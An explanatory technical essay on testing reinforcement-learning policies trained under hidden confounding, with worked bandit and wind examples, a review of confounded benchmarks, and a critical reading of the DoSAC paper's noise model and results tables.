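# Testing reinforcement-learning policies trained under hidden confounding: clean tests, noise sweeps and comparisons over few seeds

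## What hidden confounding does to a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, such as one game of Pong or one attempt by a simulated robot to walk without falling over. Training usually begins from random network weights, and the same algorithm on the same task can produce a better or worse policy depending on those weights. A training run (or seed) is one complete training from one random initialisation, and is the unit researchers repeat when they compare training methods.

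An agent can learn online, from the results of its own actions in the environment, or offline, from a fixed record of somebody else's decisions. Offline learning is attractive where further interaction would be costly, slow or unsafe, as Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) note in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the offline learner as seeing and the online learner as doing.

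Either kind of learner may face a hidden confounder, a variable that the learner never observes and that influences two quantities it relates to each other, such as an action and its outcome. Liao and colleagues give the example of driving, where road and weather conditions affect both a driver's decision to brake and the chance of an accident. If nobody recorded the conditions, a learner trained on the driving logs may find that braking and accidents go together, and may learn to brake less. The resulting policy can look good on the data that produced it and fail on the road. Researchers therefore test such policies with the hidden variable removed, left in place, or set to a range of strengths.

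### The confounded Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current state and action. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work with a confounded version. It has a hidden variable U and a demonstrator, whose decisions fill the dataset. Every time step runs in the same order:

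1. The environment draws a value u of the hidden variable.
2. The demonstrator chooses an action from the state and the hidden value, a = f_A(s, u). This rule is the behaviour policy.
3. The reward follows from all three, r = f_R(s, a, u).
4. So does the next state, s′ = f_S(s, a, u).

The learner's record holds the states, actions and rewards, but not U. This omission biases the learner's comparisons between actions because U affects the behaviour policy as well as the reward and the transition. If the demonstrator ignored U, it would not be a common cause of action and outcome. It would only be a disturbance, random variation that makes average outcomes noisier without biasing those comparisons.

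### Seeing an action and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(a) for setting an action to a from outside, whatever the demonstrator would have done. P(r | a) is the distribution of the reward in those rounds of the record where the action happened to be a. P(r | do(a)) is the distribution that would result from setting the action to a in every round. For a single state, the derivation in Liao and colleagues comes down to two lines:

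P(r | a) = Σ_u P(r | a, u) · P(u | a)

P(r | do(a)) = Σ_u P(r | a, u) · P(u)

The payoffs P(r | a, u) are the same whether we see action a in the record or set it ourselves, but they are weighted by P(u | a) in the first case and by P(u) in the second. The demonstrator's choice of a is evidence about u, so the recorded rounds with action a hold an unrepresentative mix of hidden values. If the demonstrator's choice does not depend on U, then P(u | a) = P(u), and seeing and setting a give the same reward distribution.

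A deployed policy π sets its own actions. In the model this is do(π), which replaces the behaviour policy with π and leaves the reward and transition functions unchanged. The learner therefore needs the do(a) quantities but has only the observational ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes explicit that this gap affects transitions as well as rewards, so an agent that plans several steps ahead uses the wrong probabilities for both. Building an explicit model of the environment from the log and planning inside it does not help. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) points out that such a model reproduces the rewards and transitions under the behaviour policy, which differ from those under a new policy.

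### Two arms and a demonstrator

The effect is easy to see in a problem with one state, two actions and a hidden variable U. Before every round, a fair coin sets U to 1 or 0. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0. Action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 whatever U is. The true value of A, the average reward from setting the action to A, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The value of B is 0.6, so an agent that cannot see U should choose B.

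But this learner is offline and never gets to play. It has a log from a demonstrator who does see U, and who picks A with probability q when U = 1 and with probability 1 − q when U = 0. Because the coin is fair, A turns up in half of all rounds, and the share of those rounds with U = 1 is exactly q. The logged average for A is therefore

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

while the logged average for B is 0.6 at any q. At q = 0.5 the demonstrator's choices carry no information about U, and the log gives the right value for A. Above that, the log overstates A by 0.6(q − 0.5). A learner that takes the arm with the higher logged average moves to A once 0.2 + 0.6q is greater than 0.6, which happens when q exceeds 2/3.

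| q | Logged average for A | Error in A | Learner's choice | Average reward once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | B | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.06 | B | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.09 | B | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.12 | A | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.18 | A | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | A | 0.5 |

As q rises, the error in the estimate grows gradually, but the deployed reward drops in a single step, when the learner switches away from B. Between q = 0.65 and q = 0.70, the error grows by 0.03 and the deployed reward drops by 0.1. From q = 0.70 to q = 1, the error more than doubles and the deployed reward stays the same. The switching threshold depends on the arms' rewards as much as on the confounder. If B gave a reward of 0.75, the learner would keep choosing it until q passed about 0.92. If B gave 0.51, the learner would switch at about 0.52, but would then lose only 0.01 a round.

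A learner can also reach the correct policy from a wrong estimate. A demonstrator with q below 0.5 plays A mostly at the wrong moments, so the log understates A's value and the learner correctly picks B. Its returns alone would not reveal the error. With a finite log, chance also affects which action a learner picks near the threshold. Some learners will draw a sample that favours A and others one that favours B, so their average reward will fall between 0.5 and 0.6, a figure that no single learner earns.

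Confounding explains only half of the 0.2 gap in reward per round between the misled learner and a perfect demonstrator. The perfect demonstrator (q = 1) plays A when U = 1 and B otherwise, and earns 0.7 a round. The best possible policy that can't see U earns 0.6, and the misled learner earns 0.5. The other half of the gap comes from not seeing U, so no correction to the learning algorithm can remove it.

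### Larger cases

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the reversal is more extreme. Physicians choose between two treatments knowing each patient's age, which privacy rules hide from the learner. They give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The youngest 40% of patients would recover under treatment 0, but only a smaller group, say the youngest 30%, would recover under treatment 1. Treatment 0 is therefore better, yet its recovery rate in the log is zero because everyone who received it was too old to recover on either treatment. The logged recovery rate for treatment 1 is 37.5%.

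Their inventory example has many steps instead of one. Operating errors in a store affect both the manager's orders and the profit. In the log, the average profit is 0.1 a day at every stock level and for every decision, so ordering appears to make no difference. A rule that sets orders from the stock level alone would average 0.82.

The evidence is less clear for neural networks trained on screen images. Li and colleagues used a strong Pong-playing agent as the demonstrator and hid the opponent's position and the score from the learner. The demonstrator tends to aim for the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look far better in the recorded games than they are. Two versions of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, trained on these games and never reached an effective policy. Neither did a third DQN that learned by playing the masked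 game, without confounded demonstrations. The three learning curves overlap, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from confounding and how much from the missing part of the screen.

Losing an observation can by itself greatly reduce an agent's performance. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) hid one joint angle from a simulated hopping robot. An agent that trained online without that angle reached less than half the performance of one with full observations. A low return under a hidden variable is therefore weak evidence of confounding unless it is compared with what an unconfounded learner could achieve with the same sensors.

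### Why returns under training conditions cannot reveal the error

Suppose q = 0.9 in the two-armed game. The learner predicts an average of 0.74 from arm A. An engineer who checks this against a held-out part of the log will find that A does average 0.74 there. A log a thousand times longer would confirm the figure more precisely.

A different game could produce the same log. If arm A paid with probability 0.74 regardless of U and nothing else changed, the demonstrator would still play A in half the rounds and A would still average 0.74 in them, but A would now be the better arm. No calculation from the recorded actions and rewards can distinguish the two games, even though they require opposite decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues state the general result for Markov decision processes, which is that any environment with this confounded structure has a counterpart with identical logged rewards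 and transitions but different effects of setting the action. Juliani and colleagues accordingly stress that a larger sample does not solve the problem. Extra causal assumptions or measurements can, and much of the research on offline learning under confounding, including the work of Liao and colleagues, is about which ones are enough.

Online learning removes this problem. An agent that pulls arm A without regard to U will find that it yields 0.5 and go back to B. Hidden variables can still mislead an online learner in another way. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that trains where traffic is heavy by day and light at night, because of patterns of human activity that the car does not observe. Brightness and traffic density don't affect each other, but the hidden variable makes them correlated, and a policy can come to rely on that correlation.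 Such a policy does well until some event fills the roads at night. This weakness doesn't show up in training returns, because the correlation always holds during training.

Grading only an agent's final answers may reveal little about whether it relies on a spurious cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually call for running code. They attached an irrelevant tag, made to look like a web-index label, to every factual question. On those training questions, an agent that searches because of the tag makes the same calls and earns the same reward as one that searches because it needs the facts. The researchers then put the tag on school mathematics problems. The rate of web searches was 40.1% with the tag and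 0.9% without it, while accuracy differed by only 1.4 points (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it).

The score is sometimes more sensitive. When the cue was an instruction about answer format, accuracy on the same problems was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it. The tag is a visible misleading cue rather than a hidden confounder, but both present the tester with the same difficulty, and in both cases the solution is to break the correlation on purpose and see what the agent does.

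### Changing the hidden variable

To break the correlation created by a hidden confounder, researchers change the confounder's influence at test time. The clean environment removes that influence, so a policy's return there measures how well it performs without the correlation it trained on. Researchers also test the same policies with the confounder in place, because a policy that does well in the clean environment may be of little use if the real environment stays confounded.

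Two test conditions can still miss a threshold. In the two-armed game, learners trained at q = 0.5 and at q = 0.65 both choose correctly, so anyone who tested only those values would conclude that confounding does no harm. The third test is therefore a sweep across confounder strengths. Strength is the setting that controls how much the hidden variable affects training or testing. In this game it is q, but in other environments its unit depends on how the designer built in the confounding.

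In *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran all three tests on DoSAC, a variant of the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm they designed to correct for hidden confounding. They trained DoSAC and six other algorithms on four simulated control tasks with hidden noise added to the actions, using five training runs each. They published enough averages and standard errors for others to check how far the results support the claims.

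## Building the confounded environment and checking that it is confounded

These tests mean little unless the environment contains a confounder. To build one, a designer normally needs a hidden variable U that affects both the recorded action and, by a route that does not pass through that action, the reward or the next state. If either effect is missing, U is normally just a disturbance. The noise in the DoSAC experiments appears to lack one of these effects.

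### A hidden coin that sets both action and reward

The practice of deliberately building confounded environments goes back to Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato's *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018). They wanted problems with a known right answer, so they altered two small control tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, and a collection of handwritten digits.

In Pendulum, the action is a push of between −2 and 2 units on a joint. Lu and colleagues call a strong push (1 or more in either direction) treatment T1 and a weak one treatment T2. U is a binary variable that stands for a patient's wealth and stays the same throughout each sequence. U sets the odds of each treatment and also affects an extra reward, which averages −1 after a good outcome and −200 after a bad one. The learner sees screen images, actions and rewards, but not U.

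U equals 1 in 20% of sequences. The recorded policy chooses T1 24% of the time when U = 0 and 77% of the time when U = 1. T1 is the better treatment in both groups: it produces a good outcome 93% of the time against 87% for T2 when U = 0, and 73% against 69% when U = 1. The results of seeing each treatment and of setting it follow from these probabilities by calculation:

| | Good outcomes in the record | Good outcomes when set | Mean extra reward in the record | Mean extra reward when set |
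|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 84.1% | 89.0% | −32.6 | −22.9 |
| T2 | 85.7% | 83.4% | −29.4 | −34.0 |

The record puts T2 first and the truth puts T1 first. Cases with U = 1 do worse on either treatment, and they make up 45% of the T1 rounds but only 7% of the T2 rounds. (The reversal concerns the extra reward alone. Pendulum's original reward depends on the push as well.)

The main advantage of this design is that readers can confirm the confounding with simple arithmetic. This is much harder when U is part of a simulated environment and the recorded actions come from a neural network.

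### Hiding what the demonstrator sees

A designer can also create a confounder without inventing a new variable, by taking an ordinary task with a skilled player and hiding some of the player's information from the learner. The hidden information is then U.

Li and colleagues did this with twelve Atari games to test Causal-DQN, their version of DQN for confounded demonstrations. They first disturbed parts of the screen image to find out which areas the demonstrator relied on, then covered some of those areas in the learner's copy of the game. Both arrows are easy to see in Pong, where the hidden opponent's position affects the demonstrator's choice of shot and whether the shot scores. The masked game is still winnable because the opponent follows a fixed policy and an agent that returns every ball will eventually score. To return the ball, the agent needs to see only the ball and its own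 paddle.

The mask hides something of similar importance in three other games: the right half of the ring in Boxing, the gopher's tunnel in Gopher and the radar in ChopperCommand. In six games (Amidar, Asterix, Breakout, KungFuMaster, MsPacman and Seaquest), it covers only the score and the remaining lives, and the second arrow is harder to establish. A demonstrator may well react to the score, but the displayed score does not affect how the ghosts move in MsPacman. Li and colleagues point out that score and lives can indicate the difficulty level, which affects what happens next, so confounding is possible. But their maps of what the demonstrator attends to are evidence for the first arrow only, so those six games need a separate test before anyone counts them as confounded.

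The parameter ε in their detailed pseudocode controls the strength of the confounding, though they do not present it that way. It is the probability that a random action replaces the demonstrator's. Random actions carry no information about the masked area, so a larger ε weakens the confounding, and at ε = 1 none would remain.

Masking can also make a task unlearnable for reasons unrelated to confounding, if it hides the behaviour the learner is supposed to pick up. When Li and colleagues switched to a stronger demonstrator, no algorithm learned to box, because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring and the mask hid that half. Causal-DQN succeeded once they masked the left half instead.

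Juliani and colleagues applied the same idea to simulated robots. They took public recordings of robots controlled by policies that had access to every sensor, and deleted one or more numbers from each observation. In the hopping-robot example, they removed the angle of the thigh joint, one of the eleven numbers in a full observation. The recorded policy could use this angle to choose its movements, and the angle also affects where each movement takes the body. The learner, a SAC agent, practises online and uses the recorded data only to compute bonus rewards for reaching promising states, so confounding can enter only through that data.

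The simple confounded model draws U afresh at each step, like a coin toss. When U is a thigh angle or the paddle's position in Pong, its value depends heavily on its value a moment before. A learner with memory may therefore infer part of U from earlier observations, and some of its success or failure will reflect the quality of its memory.

Juliani and colleagues went on to check that their masks did what they wanted. They used a conditional independence test, which examines whether two quantities still vary together once others are held fixed. For each dimension of the hopping robot's observations they tested two claims:

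- Given the visible state, the hidden number is independent of the recorded action.
- Given the visible state and the action, the hidden number is independent of the next visible state.

Confounding requires both claims to be false, and the tests rejected both for every dimension. The researchers also ran the tests with random noise in place of a real sensor reading and got far smaller test statistics.

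That comparison with noise is the more informative part, because the hopping record has almost three million steps, and with close to that many samples a test can reject independence even when the dependence is too small to matter. The tests also don't measure how much the confounding lowers returns, and they cover only one of the paper's six robot tasks. Even so, this kind of check is easy to run and addresses both arrows directly.

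### A sensor that responds to the hidden variable

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) builds a set of maze tasks around an exception to the two-arrow rule. The learner is an imitator, which copies an expert's recorded behaviour and never sees a reward. A four-legged robot, the "ant", crosses a maze in wind that it cannot observe. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the imitator does not and instead has a compass whose reading depends on both the body's orientation and the wind. A second set of mazes uses a humanoid robot, with earth tremors in place of wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass. In these mazes, the imitator does not know the velocity of the robot's centre of mass.

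In the simplest version, the expert cannot see the wind either. The ant's orientation affects the expert's action and the wind affects the outcome, but the action and outcome can be confounded even if neither variable affects both. This is because the compass reading is a collider, a variable with two causes, in this case orientation and wind. Fixing a collider's value makes its causes informative about each other. For example, if the compass reads east but the ant is facing north, the wind must have deflected the needle. The expert's action is evidence about the ant's orientation, so once the imitator takes the compass reading into account, the action is also evidence about the wind.

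Tagor and colleagues work through a one-step case with exact numbers. An expert at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered route, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. The wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, so the two routes succeed equally often, and the expert takes the one it is facing, which is the sheltered route two-thirds of the time. Wind also flips the compass reading.

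| Policy | Success with wind 25% of the time | Success with wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Imitator that follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Imitator that ignores the compass and always takes the sheltered route | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The compass-follower trails the expert by only 0.06 in the original weather, a difference that could easily pass for evaluation noise.

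The ant mazes show the same pattern on a larger scale. During training, imitators with and without the compass earned comparable returns. After the researchers changed the wind distribution, the four standard imitators never reached the goal of the medium ant maze, while the same four algorithms without the compass reached it in 74% to 91% of attempts. The tremor mazes are less convincing. On the large one, plain copying succeeded 5% of the time with the vibration sensor and 8% without it, each with a standard error above 2 points, and the expert itself succeeded only 7% of the time.

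### Noise added to the agent's actions

DoSAC's environments have no demonstrator and no masked sensor. The agent learns online. At each step its policy picks an action a_t, the environment adds a random vector u_t, and the simulated motors carry out the sum:

ã_t = a_t + u_t

Vo and colleagues draw each component of u_t from a normal distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1.0 for three walking robots (Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d) and 0.2 for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Nobody sees the noise, including whoever chooses the actions. They describe no link between the noise at one step and the next, and they list "temporal confounding" as a topic for future work, so every draw appears to be independent.

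The noise affects the next state, but whether it confounds depends on how it relates to the recorded action. SAC learns from a replay buffer of past transitions, which could store either the intended action a_t or the executed action ã_t. Vo and colleagues do not specify which. Let T(s′ | s, x) be the simulator's transition law, the probability of reaching state s′ when the motors execute x in state s.

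**If the buffer stores the intended action**, then

P(s′ | s, a) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a + u) · p(u | s, a) du

= ∫ T(s′ | s, a + u) · p(u) du

= P(s′ | s, do(a))

The first line averages over the values of the noise u that could have occurred with a. The second line follows because the environment draws u independently of everything that determined the state and the choice of action, so neither gives any information about u. The third follows because setting a from outside would not change the draw of u. The same three steps work for the reward. In the causal graph, U has a directed path to the outcome but not to the recorded action.

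The noise changes the transition law from T to an average of T over actions around the one the agent chose. But this is still an ordinary Markov decision process, and what the agent observes after choosing an action is a fair sample of what that action does. If the simulator clips noisy actions to a permitted range, T includes the clipping and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

**If the buffer stores the executed action**, the noise does have an arrow into the recorded action, but it has lost its other route. It can reach the next state only through ã, so once ã is known the noise has nothing to add:

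P(s′ | s, ã) = T(s′ | s, ã) = P(s′ | s, do(ã))

Either way, independent noise is a disturbance and not a confounder of action and outcome.

The choice of stored action still matters for the tests. If a learner stores intended actions, it learns what works with unreliable motors, and the dynamics change when the tester switches the noise off. Storing executed actions instead lets it learn the noise-free dynamics, which are those of the clean test. Returns can therefore differ between the noisy and clean environments even without confounding.

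### The causal graph behind DoSAC

Vo and colleagues would describe the problem differently. Their method concerns the relation between state and action rather than between action and outcome, and it aims at π(a | do(s)), the distribution of actions that would follow if someone set the state from outside. Their causal graph contains two back-door paths, meaning routes that connect state and action through a common cause:

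s_t ← a_{t−1} ← u_{t−1} → a_t

s_t ← a_{t−1} ← u_{t−1} → u_t → a_t

If the environment contained these paths, the state and the action would be confounded and DoSAC would have something to correct. The upper path requires the previous step's noise to act directly on the present action, but in the construction as described, the policy picks a_t from s_t alone and the environment then adds a fresh u_t. Past noise influences the present action only through the present state. The noise pushes the robot, and the robot responds to its new position. This response is an ordinary causal effect of state on action, and no correction should remove it. The lower path requires an arrow from u_{t−1} to u_t, which is absent because the draws are independent.

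The graph and the published noise settings therefore describe different environments. Vo and colleagues also prove that DoSAC's objective reduces to that of standard SAC when there are no hidden confounders. If the noise in their experiments is independent, this result applies there, and DoSAC's higher returns need some explanation other than the removal of confounding. They list DoSAC's code as public, so a reader could check the lines that generate the noise and fill the buffer to see whether the draws are independent and which action the learner stores.

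### What would turn the noise into a confounder

In a simple example, a robot on a line moves by a + u at each step, where a is the push it chooses (−1, 0 or +1) and u is a gust of wind, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The record contains the positions and chosen pushes but not the gusts.

Suppose first that the robot starts at 0 and chooses its push without seeing the gust. After a push of +1, it ends up at 0 half the time and at +2 the other half. Forcing a push of +1 gives the same frequencies, so there is no confounding.

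Now suppose the demonstrator sees each gust and always pushes against it. In this record the robot is always at 0, whether the push was +1 or −1. A learner would conclude that either push keeps the robot in place. But when the learner pushes +1 without seeing the gust, the robot lands on +2 half the time. The noise has the same distribution as before, and only the demonstrator's access to it has changed.

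This example also has two separate settings that are easy to confuse, gust size and confounder strength. As in the two-armed game, confounder strength depends on q, which here is the probability that the demonstrator pushes against the gust rather than with it. At q = 0.5, gusts of ±5 would be a large disturbance but not a confounder. The standard deviation in DoSAC's environments corresponds to gust size.

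Another way to confound the environment is to make the noise serially correlated. Suppose the wind is hidden and each gust repeats the direction of the last one with probability 0.9. The robot was at 0, chose a push of 0, and is now at +1. The last gust must have been +1, so the next one will average 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. If an experimenter had placed the robot at +1, its position would carry no information about the wind, and the next gust would average 0. The wind is now a common cause of where the robot is and where it goes next, which is DoSAC's lower back-door path. An experiment with gusts like these would test the method on a real confounder.

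Even then, the wind confounds the state but not yet the choice of action. If a robot chooses its push from its position alone, the push gives no information about the gust beyond what the position already gives, so comparisons between pushes made from the same position remain valid. They stop being valid if the robot that made the record also used its earlier positions and pushes to anticipate the wind, and the learner trained on that record uses only the current position.

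### A check for any paper

A reader can usually get through the first four steps with the methods section and the appendix. The last needs the simulator.

1. Write down what U is and how it changes over time. It may be a fresh draw at every step (DoSAC's noise, on the natural reading), a constant for the whole sequence (wealth in the 2018 benchmark) or a lasting part of the world (a joint angle).
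2. Find out who chose the recorded actions, and whether they knew anything about U that the learner does not. In online learning the answer is often no, because the learner chose the actions itself.
3. Look for a route from U to the reward or the next state that bypasses the recorded action. This requires knowing whether the record holds intended or executed actions.
4. Go through the learner's inputs for anything that responds to U, such as the compass. An input of this kind can create a bias even if the answer at step 2 was no.
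5. Measure the gap. Let the policy that makes the record run as usual, but at randomly chosen steps replace its action with a random one. Then compare what follows action a, from similar visible states, at the replaced steps and at the untouched ones. A difference beyond chance means that action and outcome are confounded, and its size says how badly. With independent action noise and a policy that reads only the current state, the derivation above predicts no difference at all.

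## Choosing the test conditions: the four train and test combinations

A tester who can switch the hidden variable on and off must choose whether it acts during training and whether it acts during testing. Each of the four combinations lets the tester answer a different question.

| | Tested clean | Tested confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Trained clean | How well does the algorithm learn this task with no hidden influence? | How badly does the hidden variable hurt a policy that has never met it? |
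| Trained confounded | Does the policy still work once the hidden influence is gone? | How well does the policy do if deployment resembles training? |

Cells in the same row share trained policies but differ in test environment, so the difference in return measures how sensitive those policies are to that change. Cells in the same column share a test environment but differ in training, so the difference measures how much confounded training lowered or raised return. Cells in opposite corners differ in both, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

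In 2019, researchers still usually compared algorithms by their return in training. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) showed why this is risky, using the Walker2d robot and PPO, a standard algorithm. Training and test scores rose together at first, but then the policy overfitted to its training conditions. The paper concludes that people who choose an algorithm by its training return will often choose the least robust one.

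The two-armed game shows how confounding should appear in the grid. Clean training uses a log with q = 0.5, and confounded training uses a log with, say, q = 0.9. The learner picks B after clean training and A after confounded training. The demonstrator is gone by the time the learner plays, so there is no confounding left to switch on or off. The learner therefore averages 0.6 after clean training and 0.5 after confounded training in both test columns, and all the damage appears as a difference between the rows.

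The self-driving car that Ding and colleagues describe would produce a different pattern, because its misleading correlation between daylight and traffic is part of the environment. A car trained with the correlation should do well in tests that keep it and badly in tests that remove it, while a car trained without it should do about equally well in both. A mere disturbance usually makes the noisy test harder for every policy.

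### DoSAC's results as one grid

Vo and colleagues reported results for all four combinations, but in four separate tables, two of them in an appendix. The grid below compares the average returns of SAC, DoSAC, TD3 and ACE. TD3 is a standard algorithm for continuous actions. ACE uses causal reasoning to guide exploration but does not correct for hidden confounders. The column headings give the training condition first and the test condition second. They use "noisy" rather than "confounded" because independent action noise is a disturbance, not a confounder.

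| Task | Method | Clean, clean | Clean, noisy | Noisy, clean | Noisy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | SAC | 496.0 | −47.4 | 1553.0 | 39.2 |
| Ant | TD3 | 3925.3 | −182.8 | 765.9 | −163.5 |
| Ant | ACE | 4156.4 | −80.8 | 1400.4 | 14.4 |
| Ant | DoSAC | 3501.7 | −67.3 | 2252.3 | 45.4 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 943.6 | 87.3 | 651.6 | 31.1 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 2003.3 | 216.9 | 2437.6 | 386.5 |
| Walker2d | ACE | 1464.4 | 203.2 | 3572.7 | 813.3 |
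| Walker2d | DoSAC | 2271.5 | 220.7 | 3983.5 | 820.9 |

The paper's main evidence for generalisation is the clean test after noisy training. On Walker2d, DoSAC scored 3983.5 in this test, 75% more than the 2271.5 it reached after clean training, so noisy training was not a handicap it had to overcome. TD3 and ACE, which have no correction for hidden confounders, also did better after noisy training. TD3's return rose by 22%, a small gain relative to its standard errors, and ACE's rose to 2.4 times its clean-trained level. Of the four methods, only SAC did worse after noisy training.

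The noise did more harm on Ant. In the clean test, noisy training reduced TD3's return by 80%, ACE's by 66% and DoSAC's by 36%. DoSAC's smaller loss is better evidence for it than any result on Walker2d. SAC's return tripled with noisy training, from 496.0 to 1553.0.

The order of the methods changes too. In the clean Ant test, the ranking is ACE, TD3, DoSAC, SAC after clean training and DoSAC, SAC, ACE, TD3 after noisy training. TD3 falls from second to last, so the second ranking alone could wrongly suggest that it is bad at Ant. DoSAC also leads SAC on both robots when training and testing are both clean, even though there is no confounding to correct.

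The noisy tests hide other differences. On Ant, the four noisy-trained policies have returns between 766 and 2252 in the clean test, but between −164 and 45 under noise. DoSAC keeps 2.0% of its clean-test return and SAC keeps 2.5%. On Walker2d, DoSAC keeps 21%, ACE 23% and SAC 5%. Vo and colleagues describe DoSAC as "maintaining stable performance" under noise in tasks like these two, which is hard to reconcile with its fall from 2252.3 to 45.4 on Ant.

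The results on LunarLander, where the noise is weaker, show why one method's scores can't establish that a test is demanding. SAC scores between 270 and 273 in all four train and test combinations, so the noise barely affects its score. ACE scores 261.4 when training and testing are both clean, 43.6 when only testing is noisy, and −21.6 when both are noisy.

It is unclear why noisy training should help on Walker2d. One plausible reason is that the noise pushes the robot into positions it would not otherwise reach, giving it practice recovering its balance, but the returns alone can't confirm this.

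Research on language-model agents has found effects in both directions. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that agents trained with ambiguous user instructions and imperfect tool feedback beat the baselines even on benchmarks without noise.

*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) used a similar crossed grid to test an agent that improves its own skills through experience, and got a less encouraging result on spreadsheet tasks. Clean learning raised the agent's clean-test score from 79.58 to 90.00. But under two kinds of test noise, the cleanly trained agent scored 77.50 and 78.75, which was 6.25 and 3.75 points lower than the original agent scored under the same noise. When the agent learned under the same noise used in the test, it scored even lower, at 71.25 and 70.00. So training in the deployment condition may not give the best policy for that condition.

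### Where the DoSAC text and tables disagree

The DoSAC paper misdescribes its noisy tests after noisy training in two places. The caption describes the agents as "evaluated in clean environments", but its own heading and the main text make clear that noise was present. The text also calls DoSAC the only method with "significant positive returns" on Ant and Humanoid, although SAC and ACE also had positive returns on both. DoSAC scored 45.4 on Ant and 524.5 on Humanoid, SAC scored 39.2 and 420.9, and ACE scored 14.4 and 430.7.

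The text also says that DoSAC nearly doubles SAC's performance in the clean Walker2d test, but in the table its return is about six times SAC's. It describes DoSAC as consistently ahead of the other methods when clean-trained policies are tested under noise, but on Ant DoSAC scores −67.3, behind SAC at −47.4 and PPO at −3.0. The errors both understate and overstate DoSAC's results and look like careless editing, so the tables are a better source than the text.

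### When the clean test is also an easier test

The generalisation gap is the return under the training condition minus the return under the test condition, for the same trained policies. For DoSAC on Walker2d after noisy training, it is 820.9 − 3983.5 = −3162.6. The gap is negative for all four methods on both robots. Walking is easier without noise disturbing the motors, so these gaps mostly measure the change in difficulty. A policy that had learned something false from its training could still do better without the noise.

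One way around this is to compare policies down the column, as above, because every policy then faces the same test. Another is to design a test that breaks the correlation but keeps the difficulty roughly unchanged. Ding and colleagues did this in 2023 with eight driving and robot-arm tasks, each with a "nominal" environment for training and a "shifted" one for testing.

According to the project page of Ding and colleagues, a red block is always on the right and a green block always on the left during training in their Lift task. The shifted environment swaps the sides. In Door, training pairs a low handle with a nearby door and a high handle with a distant one, and the test reverses the pairing. The robot has seen each colour, side, height and distance during training, but not in the combinations used in the test.

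Ding and colleagues divided every score by SAC's score in the nominal environment, so SAC scores 1.00 on every task there. In the shifted environments, its scores range from 0.08 (Door) to 0.81 (Crossing, a driving task). Their variant, RSC-SAC, trains partly on altered data in which one part of the observed state comes from a different moment of experience. It scores between 0.61 and 1.04 in the shifted environments and between 0.92 and 1.06 in the nominal ones, so it became more robust while losing little performance under the original conditions.

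These results cover only the confounded-training row of the grid. Without results for a policy trained on uncorrelated blocks and doors, it is hard to tell whether RSC-SAC scores 0.61 on shifted Door because it still relies on the correlation or because the task is harder.

The same paper shows that such a result may not extend to other test conditions. On Lift, RSC-SAC beats SAC by 0.98 to 0.58 when the colours swap sides, and by 0.94 to 0.77 when the test instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. At a standard deviation of 0.1, RSC-SAC no longer leads, scoring 0.44 to SAC's 0.46.

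A claim of robustness should therefore name the change that the policy withstood. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue this in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, which distinguishes changes to five parts of the interaction: the starting state, the observations, how the policy's actions are carried out, the transitions and the rewards. DoSAC's noise is closest to a change in how actions are carried out, whereas swapping the blocks changes the starting state, so success on one test is weak evidence about the other.

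### What to compare a score with

A return of 45.4 on noisy Ant is hard to interpret by itself. It helps to compare it with the returns of three reference policies: one that acts at random, one trained without the hidden variable, and one that observes it.

The random policy's score shows what is achievable without learning. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends measuring it on both the training and test conditions, with the same evaluation code as the trained policies. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight video games and tested them on 100 new ones. In Heist, agents trained for a long time scored 6.94 on the training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On the new levels they scored 3.00 and random play scored 3.15. The agents therefore did no measurably better than chance on the new levels, although the gap of 3.94 between their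 training and test scores could suggest partial generalisation if reported without the random scores.

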